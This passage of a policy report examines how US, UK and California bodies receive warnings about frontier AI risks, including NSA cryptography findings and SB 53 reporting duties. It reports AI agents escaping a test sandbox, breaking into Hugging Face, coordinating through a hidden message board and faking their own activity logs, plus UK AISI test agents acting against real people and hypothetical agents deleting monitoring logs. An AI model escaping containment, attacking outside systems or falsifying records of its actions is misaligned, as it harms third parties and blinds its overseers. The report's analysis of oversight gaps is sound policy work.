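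The restriction was either partial or temporary. NIST's page on the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that appeared only on 16 June. On 24 November the center asked for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a model gives its user. But neither document evaluates an American frontier model, and a state office or a foreign institute would most want those results to compare with a developer's notice.

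### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The order that Budd had in mind, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", gave the security agencies the central role in federal work on frontier models. According to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, it is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had planned to sign on 21 May but rejected hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among three bodies.

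The Treasury must form a clearinghouse for software flaws, consulting the NSA and CISA and collaborating with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators on a voluntary basis. The clearinghouse looks for flaws, confirms they are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. It resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it handles software flaws rather than dangerous abilities in models.

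CISA has to issue directives on defending civilian government systems. It must also make it easier for agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive tools, including access to the strongest models where appropriate. The need had become clear that spring, when, according to IFP, CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, even though the model was much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

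The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint responsibility for the tasks most relevant to notices. They must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting several other officials. The three bodies must also design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before release. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, calculates that the framework was due by 1 August. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

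Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come some time before the public gets the model. The order disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval.

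Under this definition of a frontier model, unlike the one in the state laws, a company can't determine for itself whether its model is covered. It can check whether SB 53 applies by counting its training operations, but because the order's test is classified, it has to approach the government, and in doing so it will usually reveal something about the model. That might be an effective way of getting early capability notices from willing developers. But the test measures only cyber abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered for that ability, and the order provides no channel for reporting that a model has deceived its developer.

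Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but notes the extensive procedures it creates, including the NSA's classified tests and a government-managed review period. The voluntary label also needs some qualification because, although CAISI and the framework cannot compel a developer, the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic that summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he does not name, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

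A developer that wants to warn the federal government at the end of 2026 faces roughly the following choice.

| What the developer has found | Whom it can tell | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model is very good at cyberattacks | NSA, Treasury and CISA; CAISI | Voluntary framework; testing agreement |
| An unreleased model could help to make a biological or chemical weapon | CAISI | Testing agreement |
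| A model has found flaws in widely used software | The Treasury's clearinghouse | June 2026 order; voluntary |
| A model has deceived its developer, or someone has stolen its weights | No recipient named in the order or in CAISI's published role | None |

The last row covers much of what California and New York mean by a critical safety incident. A company could still call CAISI, the Federal Bureau of Investigation or anyone else it thought suitable. It probably would after a theft, but in a case of deception it would have to guess whom to call.

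### The cryptography reports

The best-documented test of these recipients concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, Anthropic published two findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its researchers had used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

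Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that rests on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

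VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. These private conversations, which began in the summer, served as capability notices that no law required.

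The NSA responded by asking the companies to stop, which The New York Times reported on 3 December. According to Faisal's summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request before the news broke. A later article by Faisal, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), relays a Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. Reuters reported that all three companies paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did, and the joint statement announced no pause.

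On 2 December the government warned the public and urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, but its messages were inconsistent. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) compares two notices from that day. The NSA and two other federal bodies said in one that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in the other. Both statements can be true, because a weakness may be grave for secrets that must be kept for decades and harmless to someone shopping online this week, but readers had to work that out for themselves. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies coordinated reassuring statements after several days of conflicting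 warnings had unsettled markets.

The federal response was strong on some parts of capacity. Officials kept the findings secret for months, and the eventual leak revealed only that they existed, with no usable detail. Officials quickly recognised the importance of the findings, and the warning reached people with authority. The NSA published practical guidance sooner than even the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. The public explanation was the weak point, because agencies that had known about the problem for months still described its seriousness in different terms.

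It is harder to judge whether the agencies verified the findings. The NSA has the mathematicians to check such a result, and its request for a pause suggests that it believed the report, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reproduced the findings or took the companies' word. CAISI's contribution is also unclear, because VandeHei names it as a recipient but describes only what the NSA did.

People disagree about the request to pause. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and a pause leaves less to steal. Anthropic and OpenAI counter that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, made a related argument in "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography,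 not less" (December 2026). She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause can therefore be useful only for a limited time. If foreign researchers are a year behind, a pause of a few months does little harm and gives organisations time to change their encryption, but an indefinite pause would leave American defenders unaware of what their rivals had learned.

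Making a company stop its research after it reports a finding could also weaken the reporting system, because the company then has a reason to report less, or later, next time. This does not seem to have happened yet. VandeHei writes that all three companies welcomed the NSA's public warning and guidance. But the agency may not want to rely on goodwill. It is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, and limits on commercial users' use of AI models in this field, according to the Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. It also wants the first look at any significant finding, Faisal reports. If the government made that last proposal binding, the NSA would become a designated recipient with a right to notices, though only for cryptography.

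### A civilian centre or a security agency

VandeHei makes the boldest case for the NSA, calling it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, with tools that have long been secret. Much of the information needed to interpret a notice is also secret. If a developer reports that its model can break into a certain type of industrial controller, an official can't judge the urgency without knowing whether a hostile government is already trying to break into those controllers and which American facilities are exposed. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it would have to ask another agency.

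The word "only" is too strong, given what Transformer reports about CAISI's talent and the 40 evaluations it had completed by May. The NSA's advantage is also greatest in cybersecurity and cryptography, where it has decades of practice, so the cryptography reports were nearly the most favourable case it could have had. They provide little evidence of how it would handle a notice that a model can help make a pathogen, which biologists in other departments know more about, or that a model has begun to hide its behaviour from its developer.

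An intelligence agency also has a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and a weakness that nobody else knows about can help it read foreign communications until the weakness is repaired. A developer might reasonably ask whether the agency will use its warning to get the weakness repaired or to spy. In 2026 the NSA publicly pushed hard for repair. That is good evidence about this case but weaker evidence about future ones, because at least two companies knew about these weaknesses, which would have been difficult to keep secret for long.

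Supporters of a civilian centre stress trust and openness. Budd, who also praises the NSA's expertise, writes that NIST staff have become a trusted resource for the leading developers. The companies' conduct supports him to some extent, since handing over a model with its safeguards removed takes considerable trust. A civilian office can also publish its methods and results, so outside researchers can find its mistakes and the state offices that receive notices by law can learn from its work. A Cal OES official without a security clearance could read a CAISI evaluation but not the NSA's classified tests.

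The administration has weakened that argument. If CAISI cannot publish evaluations of American models, its openness loses much of its benefit. Its place in the Commerce Department creates a different conflict of interest. The department exists to promote economic growth, so it may be reluctant to act on a warning that would delay a profitable product. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department for this reason.

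Budd proposes that the two bodies work together, and much of what they would need already exists. CAISI has agreements with five of the leading developers, a group through which experts from other agencies can comment on its tests, and permission to test in classified settings. The NSA has the classified information, the staff and authority from the president to decide which models are covered. It makes sense for the NSA to lead on notices about cyberattacks or encryption and for CAISI to receive a copy. CAISI is the better first contact for nearly everything else, because its staff study AI models themselves and can bring in biologists, police or intelligence officers once they understand the problem. The June order names no recipient for these other notices. A developer that found its model deleting monitoring logs would probably call someone it already knew at CAISI, and the response would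 then depend on whether that person could get the White House's attention.

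## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's main body for understanding frontier AI, and it employs far more specialists than CAISI does. A developer that found its model deleting monitoring logs would have no legal duty to tell the government, but UK AISI would be the obvious office to contact if it chose to. UK AISI's record is the best evidence so far on whether an office with enough expertise can do its job when developers are not required to notify it.

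### Origins, resources and place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it in February 2025. According to the *Performance report* of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the new name reflects a focus on protecting the country against AI risks to national security. The trade association techUK (2025) described a broader research agenda, which includes human control of AI systems, disruption to society and the manipulation of opinion.

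The AI Security Institute states on its website that its purpose is "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It is a research and advisory body with no power to make a company hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release.

The institute's place in government is less clear than it was. The website still describes UK AISI as part of DSIT, but by October 2026 the government had a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was speaking both for that department and for the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office had also begun to answer press questions about the institute.

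In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) put the institute's technical staff at "over a hundred". Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which implies a budget of a little under $90 million and nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI has. That leaves more for computing and outside research.

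MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised a July 2026 briefing in which UK AISI argued that estimates of a model's cyber abilities depend on how much computing testers use. Tests that use too little can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. An office that can't afford more computing may therefore be falsely reassured, and so may the officials who read its reports.

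The institute has also hired well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government at lower salaries than companies pay. UK AISI could probably use its own people to staff the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but no one is obliged to send it notices.

### How it learns about risks

UK AISI learns most of what it knows about new models by testing them. DSIT reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Developers give it access before release under voluntary arrangements, and some have gone further, such as Google DeepMind, which has a memorandum of understanding with the institute on joint research. The institute can also study models after release, and it needs no permission to study those whose weights anyone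 can download.

The AI Security Institute has measured how far downloadable (open-weight) models lag behind closed models in cyber ability, which no single company could have reported. It tested leading models of both kinds and compared the release dates of those with similar results. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

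An official can use the gap as a rough estimate of how long a warning stays useful. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and reports that it is alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks. The company can restrict who uses the model and watch for misuse. If the gap holds, a model of similar ability could be free to download between May and August, and its users could remove the safeguards. Hospitals and utilities would have until then to repair their systems. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and biological knowledge may spread at a different speed. It also starts from the closed model's release, when the company may already have had the model for months.

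UK AISI gave AI agents internet access in tests of cyber ability, because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute published an incident report in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the institute then tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed the design of the tests. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, supported the work. By 1 October, UK AISI could resume most of its testing.

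The episode was embarrassing, and it shows that a body that tests dangerous models can cause incidents itself. UK AISI ran the test, so its staff also had first-hand evidence of what the agents had done and did not have to rely on a company's account.

Repeated testing also gives the institute a record of how models change over time. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of results in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute found that companies' safeguards were getting better, but testers could still get round every system's safeguards to some extent. A body that tests many companies' models over several years can notice small increases in ability by using the same tests each time, which the companies themselves often do not do.

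### Where a finding goes

The developer usually has to act first because it can repair its model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Some of these later appeared in system cards. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

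The institute has close links to senior people in government, so a junior official with a worrying report would have less trouble finding the right person than in most governments. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Narayan has a seat in cabinet. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, as interim director. The institute also works with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute promised recruits "direct lines to No. 10". Job advertisements can exaggerate, but Leung's two jobs support this claim.

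It is less clear what the senior people could do. They can strengthen the state's own defences. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots that used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Senior people can also warn the operators of essential services and press a company in private, but they have no specific power to halt the release of a dangerous model. Ministers listen to the institute more than US officials listen to CAISI, but they can block much less than those officials can.

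The NCSC and UK AISI are also working out how the government should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies that existing plans cover. Wasil and colleagues recommended this kind of preparation. The work was still under way in October 2026, so a notice that autumn would have arrived before the plan was finished.

The public learns about UK AISI's findings by two routes. The institute publishes its own research, such as the comparison of open and closed models. Findings about an unreleased model often appear in the developer's system card, where the developer chooses the wording. If the institute thought a card played down a flaw, it could object publicly, but it would have to consider whether the company would still share its next model. None of the cards that Transformer mentions is evidence of such pressure,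 and the companies did list the flaws, but the institute still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### The unfinished legislation

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the Labour government had not passed such a law by late 2026. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Its list of ten gaps includes no legal powers to obtain access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or stop deployment.

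Ministers have sounded increasingly willing to legislate. In early September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". But Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

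The most concrete step came through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October the government announced that it would consider using the bill and the wider cyber rules to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported, including the risk of AI systems evading human oversight. A week later it tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

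Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer might come within the law as a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine these powers.

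The two accounts are compatible, because a clause can grant wide powers that ministers say they want for a narrow purpose. The scope of those powers will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, and the government plans to consult industry on these. Developers therefore had no new duty to report at the end of 2026. It is also uncertain whether UK AISI would receive the reports. Under a duty that grows out of cybersecurity law, they could easily go to the NCSC or to industry regulators, which would then need the institute's help to interpret them.

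The Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a separate private member's bill that goes much further. Drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, it would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors. It is less likely to pass, because such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

### Whether expertise can make up for missing powers

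Narayan opened his October speech with Britain's early factory laws to show that laws need expert institutions to support them. Those laws were supposed to protect child workers but achieved little until the state hired inspectors in 1833. The history partly supports UK AISI's approach, because an office with legal powers but no expertise would achieve little, like those early laws. But the inspectors also had a law to enforce, while UK AISI has almost no legal backing for its expertise.

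Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. The institute finds flaws that they can fix before criminals discover them, and it does not fine them for disclosing one. A company that expected a penalty might show a regulator as little as the law allowed. Through voluntary cooperation, UK AISI has received access to unreleased models, which is more than SB 53 gives Cal OES. Developers also kept cooperating at some difficult moments. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra around its release in early September 2026, when OpenAI itself rated the model's cyber capability as "critical".

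In the same week, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the company's first release to bypass the institute. Anthropic explained that only some American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to widen the group.

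The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model.

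The administration then reversed itself. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays the Telegraph's report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The delay was longer for Mythos 5.1, which had come out in early September. Five weeks is a long wait for a model built partly for cybersecurity, especially when open-weight models may catch up within four to seven months.

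UK AISI's own capacity was also limited during those weeks. Its highest-risk cyber tests had stopped after the August incident, and most did not resume until about the end of September, so it presumably had to examine Astra without them. The White House did not cause this shortfall, and neither a cooperative company nor a new law would have helped.

The institute might not have obtained Mythos 5.1 even with legal powers. A British law would most naturally apply to models that companies offer in Britain, and Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. Under a law with wider reach, Anthropic would still have had to choose between a British order and a White House request. The Commons committee points out that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Legal powers could also lead companies to keep models out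 of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so regulation of that kind cannot explain all of the British figure.

Compulsory powers would make more difference to incidents than to testing. A company that wants its model tested has a reason to call UK AISI, but a company whose model has just deceived its engineers has much less reason to do so. It may be embarrassed, worried about lawsuits, or convinced that it has already fixed the problem. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. More testing would not close this gap, because a test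 shows only how a model behaved at the time, under conditions the testers chose. A coding agent may delete its first log three months later, on a company's private servers. UK AISI's staff would know to ask at once whether other copies of the agent were still running, but under the rules of late 2026 they could ask only if the company had chosen to tell them about the incident.

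## California's Office of Emergency Services

California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, while Britain has no such requirement. But California has no staff comparable to UK AISI's. Cal OES is a disaster agency, and the governor's budget proposed two posts for the new work. The law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Cal OES judged that OpenAI had nothing to report.

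### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law but would not face a fine under that clause.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one, a model deceiving its own developer, is reportable before anyone is harmed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, records that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They had also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

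A press release from State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Anyone who read only the press release would have expected the July break-in to be reportable.

A developer that reports to Cal OES within the usual 15 days may amend the report if it learns more. The 24-hour warning about an imminent danger to life can go to a police force or fire department instead of Cal OES.

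The drafters made the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule but did not explain how the two fit together. The developer may have to make both reports, or the urgent disclosure may replace the ordinary one, which seems to be the committee's interpretation in its analysis. If it does replace it, the developer might never report the most dangerous incidents to Cal OES, and SB 53 does not require the agency that received the urgent disclosure to forward it.

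An earlier version of the bill would also have made public large developers' assessments of risk from internal use. Under the final law, Cal OES receives only regular summaries of these assessments. The law sets no length or format for the summaries, so a company could send twenty pages or a few sentences.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that unless Cal OES analyses the summaries and shares what it learns, they could become a formality that companies file even when nothing has changed. The warning is fair, but a series of routine summaries can still be useful. If a company has written for a year that its models show no sign of evading oversight, and the next summary omits that sentence, someone who has read the earlier ones will notice.

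### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may choose to review those from the public. SB 53 does not define "review" or give the agency power to demand logs, question engineers or inspect a model. If the invented report about a deleted activity log reached Cal OES, its staff could ask whether other copies of the agent were still running, but the company could decline to answer. If it did answer, the law would prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

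SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Cal OES is not among these recipients, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The act's whistleblower provisions also count a theft of model weights that damages only property as a critical safety incident, which its reporting provisions do not. SB 53 can therefore protect an employee whose job is to prevent such a theft, even though the company has no duty to report it.

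SB 53 exempts incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. For reports on internal use, Cal OES must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality is sensible for a report on an unrepaired weakness, but it also prevents outside experts from judging whether Cal OES has understood what it received.

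Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Because the list includes the federal government, Cal OES could ask CAISI to help interpret a difficult report. The act does not mention other states, foreign governments or companies whose models might have the same fault. Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict.

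From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. A sentence about a coding agent that deceived its engineers in March might let people in the industry identify the company. To avoid this, Cal OES may publish little more than a count of incidents.

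### Two posts in an agency of 1,900

Cal OES coordinates California's response to major disasters. The governor's budget for 2026–27 includes 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the agency, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), a staff paper for a hearing on 5 March. About $2.4 billion of the $3 billion is for grants and disaster funding.

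The agency also runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose section of the website hosts the SB 53 reporting portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can use the portal to submit reports confidentially. A cybersecurity centre is a reasonable place for the portal because its staff are presumably used to protecting sensitive reports, and would recognise a stolen password or a compromised server faster than most emergency planners. However, they would have less reason to know how training can teach a model to hide its reasoning.

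The budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES's work on SB 53. Cal OES was also to get three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. The state Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million, more than three times the SB 53 funding for Cal OES, which reads the reports. The subcommittee's staff advised leaving these proposals open at the March hearing.

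The money was for a budget year that began in July, six months after the reporting duty took effect. The bill's fiscal analysis had left out Cal OES's costs, which the administration blamed on late amendments. The agenda describes the money as being for establishing the two reporting mechanisms, and does not mention anyone to analyse the reports.

Whether two people are enough depends on how much they receive. At the cost per report that O'Brien and colleagues estimated for their coordinator, $618,000 would cover between 8 and 77 reports a year. If six large developers each sent a risk summary every quarter, the office would receive 24 summaries a year in addition to any incident reports. A summary should take less work than an incident report, so the proposed budget could probably cover a year with few incidents, but it would leave little for a sudden surge.

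Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject, Michael Chen. While at the University of Oxford, he worked with Singer, Ziosi and others to write the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53. He could explain to colleagues what the law's drafters were trying to achieve and which questions a report leaves open. The budget also proposed two positions for writing a playbook on AI and cybersecurity under a separate law, and those staff might help with notices about cyberattacks. But Cal OES could not test a model itself, as UK AISI does, and would have to rely on someone else to do so.

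Cal OES has a poor record of learning from past events. After a disaster, it is supposed to write an after-action report on what went well and what did not. A California Legislature analysis of AB 2475, a bill about these reports, found 23 unfinished, some dating back to 2017. A state audit covered by LAist examined three possible causes: too few staff to research and write the reports, uncooperative local agencies, and confusion about when the deadline starts. The auditors worried that one place could not learn from another's mistakes.

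The yearly AI report has the same purpose, and a staff shortage could also delay it. But it should be much shorter than a wildfire study, and SB 53 sets a clear date for it.

Cal OES has also struggled to replace the state's 911 telephone system, a far larger technical project. It expected to finish in 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. The subcommittee's staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems. A web portal is much easier to build than a telephone network, but legislators have some reason to ask for details when Cal OES tells them its new reporting system works.

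There is no public count of the SB 53 reports so far. Cal OES gives none on the portal's page, and the first yearly report is not due until January 2027, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers have reported any incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the incident that tested the law began while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and was running them in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models escaped, reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems.

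Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on 16 July. It had counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Days after Hugging Face had shut down the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A California State Assembly background paper dates OpenAI's public statement to 21 July.

The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published more detail in late August. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, summarises their findings for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed,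 at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

On 10 August, before that report came out, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), listed Anthropic and OpenAI on the first panel, and Cal OES and the security company Palo Alto Networks on the second. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

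The statute bears him out on three of its four clauses.

| What SB 53 makes reportable | What happened | Was the clause met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents entered another company's systems; no known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
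| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents; no known death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking ability | Arguable |

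Under SB 53, the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk include an unsupervised cyberattack and evading a developer's control. The agents did both, but the incident fell short of the clause on catastrophic risk because the damage was too small. The damage depended on the target, so luck played a large part in whether the clause applied. If the agents had inferred that the answers were on a hospital's network, the same behaviour might have injured patients, and OpenAI would then have had to report it as a loss of control.

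The deception clause is harder to dismiss. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also described the duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. The statute's exclusion is narrower. It covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so a model that falsifies records of its own activity during the test is doing something the test was not designed to elicit.

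OpenAI could reply that it had asked its models to defeat security measures, with their filters off, so attempts to get around its own controls were a natural result. It could also argue that the incident did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no plan to hurt anyone. The first argument seems weak, because a company that wanted to study deception would have set up its test to catch it. The second is stronger, because nobody has settled how much extra risk is material, and faked log entries do not in themselves bring a disaster much closer. But hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company, and some falsified records their developer could have used to detect it. It is hard to think of an incident without casualties that would demonstrate increased risk if this one does not.

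Snow testified before the investigators published their findings about the logs, so his answer was easier to defend on the public evidence then than it was later that month. Cal OES did not change its position. In a statement to Mission Local for the 9 September article, a spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This is right as a general principle. If a criminal steals an accountant's password at an AI company, the theft has no bearing on the company's models, and a two-person team should not have to read about it. But at Hugging Face the models carried out the attack themselves, and the principle does not explain why Cal OES would not want to hear about that.

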